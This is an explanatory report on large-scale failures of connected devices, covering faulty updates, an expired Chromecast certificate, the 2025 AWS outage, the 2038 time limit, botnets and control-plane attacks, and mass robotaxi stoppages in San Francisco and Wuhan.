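Two other failures in 2026 were similar but less serious. An update that Philips began to release on 4 June left some Hue Bridge Pro hubs, which control household lights, unresponsive. Public warnings came more than three weeks later (McNeal, 2026, *Don't update! Hue Bridge Pro users warn about smart home hub bricking*). Philips eventually offered free replacements and released a newer update to prevent the fault (Chen, 2026, *Philips offers free replacements after update bricked smart lighting hubs*). Earlier,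 in the spring, an update stopped some Samsung washer-dryers from washing. Some owners fixed theirs by restoring the original factory settings several times (Android Authority, 2026, *Samsung update failure leaves users without clean clothes*).

### A certificate that expired

A device can also fail without any change to its software if a digital certificate expires. A certificate is a file that confirms the identity of a device or server. It carries an expiry date and the signature of a certificate authority, an issuer that the machine checking it already trusts. Before two machines exchange data, one checks the other's certificate, including its signature and dates. If the issuer's own certificate has expired, the check fails even though the hardware works and the signature is genuine.

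An expired certificate stopped the second-generation Chromecast, which plays internet video on a television, and the Chromecast Audio. Google had created an intermediate certificate authority for these products in 2015 with a ten-year life, and it expired on 9 March 2025 at 16:44 UTC, according to Thomson (2025). Users who then tried to play something saw a message that their device was untrusted. 9to5Google reported that seemingly every user of the two models had the problem, and the complaints on Google Nest Community (2025) include messages in English, Italian and Portuguese.

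Google fixed the Chromecasts with a firmware update that moved them to a new certificate authority, valid until 2045 (Gülen, 2025, *Your Chromecast might work again*). The update began to reach users later that week, and nobody had to repair the devices in person because they could still download it. But Google had to warn people not to try a factory reset, which rescued some washing machines but made this failure worse. According to Lon.TV's *2nd Generation Chromecast DRM Certs Expired*, people who had already reset their Chromecast couldn't set it up again until Google had also updated its phone app.

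An expired certificate in a mobile network can affect far more devices than one in a single company's products. In 2018, an expired certificate in software from the equipment maker Ericsson cut off millions of smartphones in Britain and Japan and caused problems in almost a dozen countries, as Make Tech Easier reports. The phones had no defect, and any meter or vehicle that relied on the same networks would also have lost its connection, whoever made it. In a smaller case in 2020, an expired certificate stopped several channels on Roku's television devices, and Roku asked customers to install an update manually, according to TechRadar's *Your smart home devices could all be about to stop working*.

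An expired certificate is in some ways a worse shared fault than a bad update, because it expires for every device at the same second, while a company can withdraw an update before all its devices have installed it. But the company knows the expiry date years in advance. The Chromecast failure was avoidable, and seems to have happened mainly because nobody had the job of renewing the certificate for a ten-year-old product.

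### A cloud service that lost its address

The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, was much harder to foresee. It began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, in a group of data centres in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Before connecting to it, a program looks up the database's address in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use.

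AWS updates these addresses automatically. One program writes plans for where to send traffic, and three copies of a second program, in separate locations, apply them. That night, one copy was unusually slow. While it worked, another copy applied a newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow copy then replaced the newer plan with its own outdated one, because it had checked that its plan was current only at the start. The faster copy deleted the outdated plan, which was now in use, and every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared. The automatic system couldn't repair the empty record, so engineers had to fix it.

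The three backup copies shared a fault because they ran the same flawed software and changed the same record. The failure happened when two copies interfered with each other, so a single copy could not have caused it.

Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but by then the failure had spread. The system that starts new virtual servers needs DynamoDB for the regular check-ins it must make with each physical machine. These check-ins lapsed during the outage. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that they expired again before it could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began to restart parts of the system, which cleared the queue by 5:28.

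The recovery caused further problems. Because of a large backlog of network settings, new servers went into use before their settings arrived, and automatic health checks failed even on working equipment. Load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, then removed healthy capacity and later restored it. These repeated changes slowed the health checks and triggered a wider automatic removal of capacity, which engineers switched off at 9:36 a.m. The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours, until 2:20 p.m., and the original fault accounted for less than a fifth of that time.

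Servers that were already running kept working, and the main damage was confined to one region, but some services elsewhere depended on that region. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any AWS region because a defect sent a login request to the affected region in Virginia.

Household devices stopped as well. Users of Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers reported that they weren't working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). Some owners of Eight Sleep beds, which heat or cool the mattress, found them stuck upright or with the heat on full, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*. Even the beds' temperature buttons needed an internet connection, according to *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent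 beds are a bad idea*. The buttons and heater are in the same bed, so Eight Sleep could easily have designed them to work without a server.

### The clock that runs out in 2038

Many computers store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1 January 1970, UTC. Older software often keeps this number as a signed 32-bit integer, meaning that one of 32 binary digits gives the sign and the other 31 give the size. The largest number it can hold is

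2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647.

A signed 32-bit count of seconds since the start of 1970 (UTC) reaches its maximum value, 2,147,483,647, at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later it typically wraps round to −2,147,483,648, which corresponds to 20:45:52 UTC on 13 December 1901.

The effect depends on what the device does with the date. A simple motor controller may not use it at all. A thermostat might follow the wrong day's schedule. The problem could be more serious for a device that checks certificates. If its clock read 1901, no certificate would be valid yet, and it might reject every server, including the one with the repair. Restarting wouldn't help for long, since the device would fetch the correct time and fail again. Setting the clock back a few years might keep some devices running, but their certificates and records would then have the wrong dates.

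Devices with cheap 32-bit processors, long lives and few updates, such as meters, building controls and industrial equipment, are the most exposed. Modern phones and servers generally use 64-bit time, which won't run out for billions of years, but they may still exchange data with older systems or store dates in a 32-bit format. Linux, which runs many connected devices, has supported 64-bit time on 32-bit processors since 2020, but a manufacturer still has to rebuild the rest of the device's software to use it. New equipment can also be affected, since a meter installed today with a working life of fifteen years will still be in service in 2038.

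Some software will reach the 2038 limit early because it handles future dates. The new Chromecast certificate authority, for example, expires in 2045. A program that stored that date in 32 bits would read it as around 1909 and treat the certificate as long expired.

An engineer can test a device by setting its clock to a minute before the limit, letting it run past and then restarting it. Such tests have found faults. In 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that a console for monitoring fuel tanks, the ProGauge MagLink LX4, couldn't handle times beyond a certain value, which could block logins and put the console out of service. This example shows that the problem exists in equipment on sale, but somebody would have to test a representative sample of devices to find out how common it is.

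Smaller date errors have already stopped machines from several companies at once. On 29 February 2024, payment terminals at unstaffed fuel stations across New Zealand failed because the payment software shared by several fuel brands couldn't handle the leap day. That fault was limited to one country and lasted less than a day. The 2038 limit would arrive everywhere at the same instant, but manufacturers have more than eleven years to prepare, and different products would fail in different ways, or not at all.

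### How the failures compare

| Failure | Devices affected | Reach | Duration | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million, under 1% of Windows machines | Worldwide | Ten days until about 99% were back | Mostly by hand at each machine |
| Chromecast, 2025 | Apparently all of two models | Wherever people used them | At least four days | Remote, plus a new app for some users |
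| Jeep, 2025 | 24,238 cars with the faulty software, at most a few hundred reports | At least the US and Canada | Up to a week | Remote change on the company's servers |
| AWS, 2025 | Unknown share of cloud-dependent devices | One AWS region, with users in many countries | 14.5 hours | Engineers at AWS |
| Hue Bridge Pro, 2026 | Some hubs of one model | Unknown | Weeks for some users | Replacement hubs |
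| Samsung refrigerators, 2026 | Unknown share | South Korea | Over a week for some users | Technician visits, reportedly with new circuit boards |

The number of devices affected does not reliably predict how long a failure lasts. Google repaired the Chromecast fault remotely within days, even though it hit nearly every unit. The refrigerator fault affected only some customers in one country, but technicians were still making repairs the following month. The main difference was that the Chromecasts could still download a repair.

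Only the AWS outage was clearly a cascade, and it spread among Amazon's own systems. The beds and doorbells failed from a common cause, the loss of a service they all needed. The CrowdStrike, Jeep, Chromecast and appliance-update incidents were also common-cause failures. The CrowdStrike crash had knock-on effects on businesses, such as airline delays that continued the next day, but one computer's crash did not cause another's. The clock limit would also begin as a common-cause failure, but it could start a cascade if it stopped equipment that other systems depend on.

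The CrowdStrike failure came closest to a global shutdown, disrupting important services on several continents for days. But most Windows computers kept working, and technicians could use them to look up instructions and prepare the repair. A fault that also disabled the tools for fixing it would be much harder to repair. AWS had a mild version of this problem because some of its engineers' tools relied on its DynamoDB database. The engineers had to restore those tools before they could finish repairing the database's addresses, and customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours.

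## Can an attacker disable whole populations of devices?

In October 2023 an attacker disabled more than 600,000 internet routers in the United States within three days. All of them belonged to customers of one provider, and no confirmed attack has done the same to several unrelated providers at once.

An attacker can reach a whole population of devices in three ways. Malicious code can spread from one device to the next. An attacker can also search the internet for devices with a known weakness and hijack each one remotely. Or the attacker can break into an operator's control plane and send commands that the devices accept as genuine. The second method works only on devices that share the weakness, and the third works only on that operator's fleet.

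### An infection among smart lamps

In *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2016), Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues showed how an infection could pass between Philips Hue lamps by radio, without using the internet. Lamps of the same model shared one secret key for checking new firmware. After recovering the key, the team could make a lamp accept altered firmware. A lamp is meant to obey a new controller only from a few centimetres away, but a flaw allowed the team to take over lamps from a moving car more than 70 metres away, and later from a drone.

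Ronen and colleagues used percolation theory, with the lamps as nodes, to estimate whether such an infection could spread from lamp to lamp across a city. They calculated that it could cross Paris, which has an area of 105 square kilometres, within minutes if the city had more than about 15,000 lamps, but would die out if there were fewer. They thought Paris had almost certainly passed that number already.

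The calculation assumes that lamps are in random places and that any two less than 100 metres apart can infect each other, according to a summary of the study, *IoT goes nuclear* (2017). Points scattered at random on a flat surface form a large cluster when each has about 4.5 neighbours within range on average. A circle with a radius of 100 metres covers 0.0314 square kilometres, so the threshold is

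N = 4.5 × 105 / 0.0314 ≈ 15,000.

The random networks described earlier need an average of only one link per node. Lamps need more because two lamps close together have mostly the same neighbours, so many infection attempts reach lamps that are already infected.

The threshold depends heavily on the range. If walls reduced the range to 50 metres, each circle would cover a quarter of the area and Paris would need about 60,000 lamps. Real lamps also come in groups, and ten lamps in one flat reach hardly any further than one, so the number of homes with lamps is probably a better guide than the number of lamps. Just above the threshold, an infection could cross the city and still miss many lamps in isolated pockets.

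Ronen and colleagues demonstrated the takeover flaw on a small number of real lamps and calculated the citywide spread from it. Philips fixed that flaw after they reported it, although they warned in their presentation that the update process was still vulnerable. If an attacker had used both flaws before the fix, the damage could have been permanent, because malicious firmware can block all later updates. But the infection would have stopped at the edge of the city, where lamps are too sparse for it to spread, and an attacker would have had to start a new one in every other city.

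Protecting only some of the devices can stop an infection of this kind. *Safeguarding the IoT from Malware Epidemics* (2020) models devices scattered across an area, with firewalls that each protect the devices around them. It proves that for any density of devices there is a critical density of firewalls, above which an infection cannot spread without limit.

### NotPetya

Malicious code can spread over computer networks regardless of distance. On 27 June 2017, attackers used a control plane, the update system of the Ukrainian accounting program M.E.Doc, to distribute NotPetya, which made Windows computers unusable by encrypting their data. NotPetya then spread by contagion, copying itself from the first computer in an office to others by using a flaw in Windows and stolen passwords. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw three months earlier, but a single unpatched computer could hold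 passwords that let NotPetya into many computers that already had the fix.

Microsoft detected NotPetya infections in Ukraine and 64 other countries. It spread out of Ukraine mainly through the private networks of international companies that had an office or a business partner there. Because it didn't search the whole internet for victims, a company with no such link was fairly safe, even if its software was old.

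The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days, according to its chairman. Lorries queued outside some of its port terminals because the gate control systems had stopped. At Chernobyl, staff measured radiation by hand after the computers for automatic monitoring went down. The gates and sensors were not faulty themselves, but they relied on ordinary Windows computers that had failed.

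NotPetya is the best evidence that contagion can disrupt physical operations on several continents at once. It also shows why attackers might hold back, since code that spreads by itself can easily return to the country that released it. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack, yet the Russian oil company Rosneft reported that hackers had hit its servers the same day.

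### Botnets

A botnet is a set of hijacked devices that one attacker commands together. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, made botnets of household devices famous. It took over cameras, video recorders and routers whose owners had never changed the factory password, and each hijacked device then searched for more. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices. In October 2016 attackers used a Mirai botnet for a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send so much traffic to a target that it stops responding. The target was Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's address system. The hijacked cameras kept working, but many people in the United States and Europe couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix and other sites.

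A month later, a Mirai variant did disable devices, apparently by accident. It tried to infect the routers of Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany. The infection failed, but the attempts crashed the routers, and about 900,000 customers lost their connection. A restart and new firmware fixed the routers, and most customers were back online within a couple of days. The attacker had wanted working routers for a botnet, so botnet operators' interest in keeping devices running is only a partial safeguard.

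Today's botnets are larger, and many of their devices are cheap Android television boxes that were already infected when their owners bought them. BadBox 2.0 grew this way, according to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of television boxes, built the botnet into its own products and sold access to criminals. Telehealth devices, karaoke machines and advertising screens contained the same malicious software, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

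Many of these boxes serve residential proxy networks, which rent out home internet connections so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. A home router normally blocks connections from strangers, but a proxy inside the home can let them in. Krebs on Security reports that the Kimwolf botnet exploited a weakness in proxy services to reach other devices in the same homes, and very quickly infected millions of boxes. ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025) cites a December 2025 count by the security team XLab.

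The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* covers four botnets, including Kimwolf, and describes attacks of about 30 terabits per second. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) covers another network, NetNut.

| Botnet | Estimated size | Main use | Action against it |
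|---|---|---|---|
| BadBox 2.0 | Over 10 million Android devices | Advertising fraud | Google sued the operators in July 2025 |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | Over 3 million devices in total | DDoS attacks | The US, Canada and Germany targeted the operators and their servers in March 2026 |
| NetNut, also known as Popa | At least 2 million devices | Renting out home connections | Google disabled its accounts and the FBI seized domains in July 2026 |
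| XCPE | Over 1.3 million television boxes | Renting out home connections, advertising fraud | Google and partners dismantled it in late October 2026 |

The numbers can't be added up, because one device may belong to several botnets. For example, Google's researchers found NetNut components made for BadBox 2.0. They also expect the action against XCPE to cut criminals off from at least 10 million devices outside that botnet. Ten million is only about one in 2,100 of the world's connected devices. If every BadBox device stopped working at once, many households would lose streaming, but basic services would continue.

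Most of these operations removed the servers that sent the commands but left the infected devices in people's homes. The results are mixed. DDoS attacks above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters such traffic, thinks the March operation is the likely reason, but that operation came before the second quarter began, so other causes may have contributed. Network-level attacks as a whole rose 38% over the same period, and new botnets have appeared.

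Proxy networks can also recover by buying capacity from competitors. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw operators who had lost devices do this after Google disrupted a network called IPIDEA in January 2026. Technical repairs may have a more lasting effect. Krebs on Security reports that dozens of proxy providers fixed the weakness that the Kimwolf botnet had used, which helped break it into much smaller pieces.

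### The routers that never came back

In 2023, an attacker used the same kind of access that a botnet uses to destroy routers in the United States. According to a May 2024 investigation by Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, the number of modems that internet scans could find on one internet provider's network fell by 49% between 25 and 27 October 2023. The attacker had installed Chalubo, a malicious program already in wide circulation, and used it to destroy the routers' firmware, so the provider had to replace the routers.

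Black Lotus Labs didn't name the provider, but journalists matched the details to Windstream. Much of the provider's service area was rural, so some customers probably had few other ways to get online. A household that loses its router can also lose contact with its alarm, thermostat and medical monitor, even if those devices still work.

Chalubo was active on routers in many countries at the time, but the destruction was limited to this one provider. The attacker may have singled out this provider, or may have had a way into its equipment that didn't work elsewhere. Black Lotus Labs couldn't establish how the attacker first got in, and nobody has publicly explained the motive. If the attacker chose to limit the attack to this provider, the 600,000 routers are a poor guide to how large such an attack could be.

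### Commands from the control plane

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers entered the network that managed satellite modems for the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory, and tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe went offline. The satellite was undamaged. Viasat found that a factory reset could restore the modems, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was quicker for many customers.

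In Germany and neighbouring countries, 5,800 Enercon wind turbines lost remote monitoring and control. Their combined capacity was 11 gigawatts, roughly that of ten large nuclear reactors. They kept generating electricity because each turbine had its own controller. But engineers could no longer detect faults remotely or restart a stopped turbine without visiting it, so relying on the local controllers would have become less adequate the longer the outage lasted.

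The attack affected many countries because the satellite served many countries, but it did not spread beyond the network that the attackers had entered. Viasat's airline and government customers used separate systems and kept their service. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia. The aim was presumably to disrupt Ukrainian communications, in which case the effect on the German turbines would have been accidental.

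A more recent attack, on 11 March 2026, disrupted internal Microsoft systems worldwide at Stryker, an American company that makes hospital beds, defibrillators and surgical equipment. It did not affect the company's medical products. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attackers misused Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage their staff's computers and phones, to erase data from thousands of devices. Such software usually has a legitimate command for erasing a lost or stolen device, so an attacker with administrator access may not need malicious code to destroy data.

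The number of erased devices is uncertain. According to the security company SOCRadar, a source familiar with the investigation told the news site BleepingComputer that it was nearly 80,000 in three hours. That would be about seven a second. Whooley (2026) reports that Handala, an Iran-backed group that took credit for the attack, claimed more than 200,000 systems and said that Stryker had shut offices in 79 countries. The group had an obvious reason to exaggerate. SOCRadar notes that Stryker hasn't publicly confirmed the full sequence of the attack.

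Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) at first ruled out malware, but on 23 March reported a malicious file that had helped the attackers hide. The file couldn't spread, so the attack didn't work by contagion. It delayed orders, manufacturing and shipping, and some patients who needed personalised implants had their surgery postponed. Stryker had fully restored its operations by 10 April, about a month after the attack.

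According to Stryker, none of its medical products failed. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but it gave specific technical reasons. Its defibrillators and connected beds don't depend on its corporate network, and its hospital communication services run on customers' own equipment or on Amazon's and Google's clouds. SurgiCount, a system used in operating theatres, can work without Wi-Fi for up to 30 days. The separation wasn't complete, because one service, Vocera Ease, used a Microsoft login system that the attack happened not to reach. Some hospitals or their software suppliers also seem to have paused data transmissions from Stryker's defibrillators as a precaution, even though the attackers hadn't touched that system and it still worked.

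The damage from a stolen control plane depends on how many devices it manages and how much its commands can do to them. CrowdStrike's accidental failure affected about a hundred times as many computers as the Stryker incident, based on the highest figure reported from a source close to the Stryker investigation. An attacker with CrowdStrike's access could presumably have sent something worse than a faulty rule, and could have tried to block the repair.

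### Why most hijacked devices keep working

Criminals who control millions of devices usually want them to stay on. They can make money from a television box, through fraud or through its internet connection, only while it works, and its owner may replace it if it breaks. Spies have a similar interest in keeping devices running. According to the U.S. Justice Department, Integrity Technology Group, a company in Beijing, built and controlled a botnet. The FBI assesses that the company was also responsible for break-ins by Flax Typhoon, a group of China-based hackers that has targeted governments and manufacturers. Destroying the devices would have exposed the operation and ended its usefulness.

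The rarity of mass destruction is therefore weak evidence that attackers can't cause it. The operators of XCPE could install more malicious software on the devices they controlled, and software with enough control over a device can often erase what the device needs to start. But control doesn't always allow permanent damage. Mirai ran only in temporary memory, so a restart removed it, and code that destroys one model of router may not affect another.

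In 2017 the security company Radware discovered BrickerBot, malware built to disable poorly protected devices of many makes. Its anonymous author claimed to have disabled more than 10 million in about a year, supposedly to stop botnets such as Mirai from using them. Nobody has confirmed the figure. If it is roughly right, an attacker has already disabled about as many devices as the largest botnets contain, without causing a general breakdown, because the damage was spread over a year and across many unimportant devices.

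Access can also pass to someone with a different motive. The U.S. Justice Department says the operators of Aisuru and the other three botnets sold the use of their devices to other criminals. An operator would lose money if a customer destroyed the devices, and would probably try to prevent it. But a government at war could pay more. Viasat and Stryker were both targeted during international conflicts, when disruption itself had value.

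Accidental faults in unrelated products rarely appear on the same day, but an attacker who had secretly gained access to several fleets could disable them together. Suppose an attacker has access to ten fleets, with an 80% chance in each of staying undiscovered until the chosen day. If discoveries are independent, the chance of keeping access to all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, but the attacker would still have eight on average. The discoveries would probably not be independent, because investigators who found the attacker's tools in one fleet could warn the operators of the other nine. Finding a way into each fleet also takes time and skill, although AI tools that discover software flaws may reduce both.

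## What happens when a fleet of self-driving cars loses its support?

Driverless taxis stopped in the middle of traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026. There is no public evidence of an attack in either case. In San Francisco the cars worked, but they needed more help than the remote staff could give. In Wuhan they stopped because of a fault. Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go service there, still hadn't explained the fault five months later.

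### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the power company PG&E cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request for a remote assistance agent to confirm that it can safely cross, and it waits until it gets an answer.

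Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic lights were out from noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. But Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* reports that the city received its first complaint about a stalled Waymo at around 2:30 p.m., about 15 minutes after the fire department got the call about the substation. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began to bring some cars back because its own buildings had lost power.

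At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their normal level and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At 5:46 Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 and resumed them in most areas the next day. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that Lurie sent five such messages in three hours, so some cars were still in the way long after the suspension.

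Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help, an average of just under two per car. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it confused stops with cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly reported the number as stoppages.

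SFCTA also counted at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car. That is just under 4% of 1,593, which matches Waymo's figure. Even if each retrieval involved a different car, only about 8% of the cars in the area needed retrieving, and some of those had parked out of the way of traffic.

Not all the stops involved dark signals. Waymo's total includes cars that got stuck in traffic or behind other vehicles, and Waymo says that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. The company also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

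The harm depends on how long the cars were stopped as well as on the number of stops. If the average stop lasted three minutes, the cars stood still for about 80 hours in total; if it lasted twenty, the total was more than 500 hours. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. If the blackout had already stopped the car that blocked firefighters heading to the substation, this would be a small real-world example of damage passing in both directions between two systems, because the power failure disabled a car that then delayed the response to it. But SFCTA doesn't give the length of that delay, so there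 is no evidence that it prolonged the blackout.

### When requests exceed staff

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (February 2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. A blackout in San Francisco wouldn't cut off their power, but if the same agents serve several cities, a surge of requests from San Francisco could slow their answers to cars in Phoenix.

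All seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). An example with invented numbers can still show how a queue of requests for help grows.

Suppose each answer takes one minute on average, so that 70 agents can handle 70 requests a minute. If 63 requests a minute arrive at random, the agents are busy 90% of the time, yet the average wait for a free agent is only about three seconds. At 99% of capacity, the average wait is a little over a minute. Above 100%, the wait keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts. With 80 requests a minute, ten more cars join the queue every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting.

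A waiting car doesn't send new requests, so the queue eventually levels off. Suppose 800 cars are in the dark area, and each needs help once every five minutes of driving. If they were all moving, they would send 160 requests a minute, but the agents can handle only 70. The queue grows until only 350 cars are moving, because 350 cars send 70 requests a minute. The other 450, more than half the fleet, are standing still for about six and a half minutes at a time, even though no car is broken and every agent is working at full speed.

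With a large team, waits stay short until almost everyone is busy, so there is little warning before they grow. That may be why Waymo noticed no serious problem for hours and then had a large one within minutes. But the sun set shortly before 5 p.m. that day, and darkness or evening traffic may also have increased the number of requests.

The order in which staff answer cars' requests for help also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering a car at the back of a line might not help until the car in front had moved. Smith suspected that the industry lacks good systems for sorting and assigning requests during a surge, which could make delays longer than a shortage of staff alone would. Stalled cars also cause congestion, which creates more situations in which cars need help. The blackout was a common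 cause of stalls across the fleet, but this feedback could have made them cascade to more cars.

The overload also affected the phone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A few dedicated staff could answer 31 calls over an afternoon and evening. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had slowed responses on this line, so apparently no staff were fully reserved for emergency calls.

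Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. By the end of January 2026, it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask less often. In the hypothetical example, if the cars needed half as much help, the number of stationary cars would fall from 450 to about 100.

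These changes address dark traffic lights, but other conditions can also affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco's holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Human drivers get stuck in floods and jams too, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so they can all fail in the same way.

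### The stoppage in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police said more than 100 cars had stopped, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

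Help was unreliable. One passenger reached customer service within seconds through the car's emergency button and got out safely. Another said the system repeatedly cut off emergency calls from the car, and that they had to call the customer line more than 20 times to reach anyone, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The police reported no injuries.

The police gave only a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause, but some press accounts are more specific. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published in July, says that 80 to 100 cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. According to the commentary, this triggered a safety strategy that made each car stop where it was, and several rear-end collisions followed. The article gives no source for this explanation, although customer service also told one passenger that there was a network fault.

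A lost cloud connection, a faulty update or an expired certificate would each explain why so many cars stopped at about the same time. The reports describe stoppages only in Wuhan, although Baidu was also running robotaxis in other cities, so the fault may have been in equipment or software that only the Wuhan fleet used. Baidu had hundreds of cars in Wuhan, and the fault may not have stopped all of them.

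On 1 April, Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that it had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. In July most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks. The effects also reached beyond Wuhan. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months and had restored it by late July.

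Rides returned to three Wuhan districts in early August. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) describes this as a cautious restart in suburban areas with less traffic. Passengers in one district completed trips, while users in another waited a long time without getting a car. The city's transport bureau had promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the exact cause or the repairs, but it had updated its terms of service to list network faults, interrupted communication, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

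The technical failure seems to have lasted hours, but the loss of service lasted four months. An unexplained fault can keep working machines out of service because nobody can show that it won't happen again. Regulators can also stop fleets that never had the fault, so a shutdown can spread between companies that share no software.

### How many stopped cars block a city?

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) studied what would happen if hackers suddenly immobilised many ordinary connected cars. The calculation doesn't depend on why the cars stop, so it applies equally to a faulty update or a lost cloud service.

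Their formula gives the probability P that stopped cars completely block a road:

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) × (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ)

Here ℓ is the number of lanes, L is the length of the road and ρ is the number of stopped cars per kilometre in each lane. The distance s is 14 metres, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. If the centres of two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are less than s apart along the road, no other car can pass between them.

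Take a two-lane road that is one kilometre long, with six stopped cars in each lane. For any one pair of cars in different lanes, the chance of being too close together is

0.014 × (2 − 0.014) = 0.0278,

or about one in 36. There are 6 × 6 = 36 such pairs, so on average about one of them blocks the road. The probability that none does is (1 − 0.0278)³⁶ = 0.36, which leaves a probability of 0.64 that the road is blocked. The calculation treats the pairs as independent even though they share cars, but Vivek and colleagues found that the formula closely matched their traffic simulations and the recorded positions of real drivers.

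The risk rises quickly because doubling the number of stopped cars on a two-lane road quadruples the number of pairs. An extra lane helps a lot when there are few stopped cars. The formula gives these probabilities for a one-kilometre road:

| Stopped cars per km in each lane | Two lanes | Three lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan, blocking each street at random with the probability the formula gave for its length and number of lanes. The street network broke up by percolation. Below about ten stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small areas lost their connection to the rest. At about 13, the largest connected part of the network was no longer much larger than the second largest, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. In medium traffic, about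 30% of all vehicles would have to stop to reach that density.

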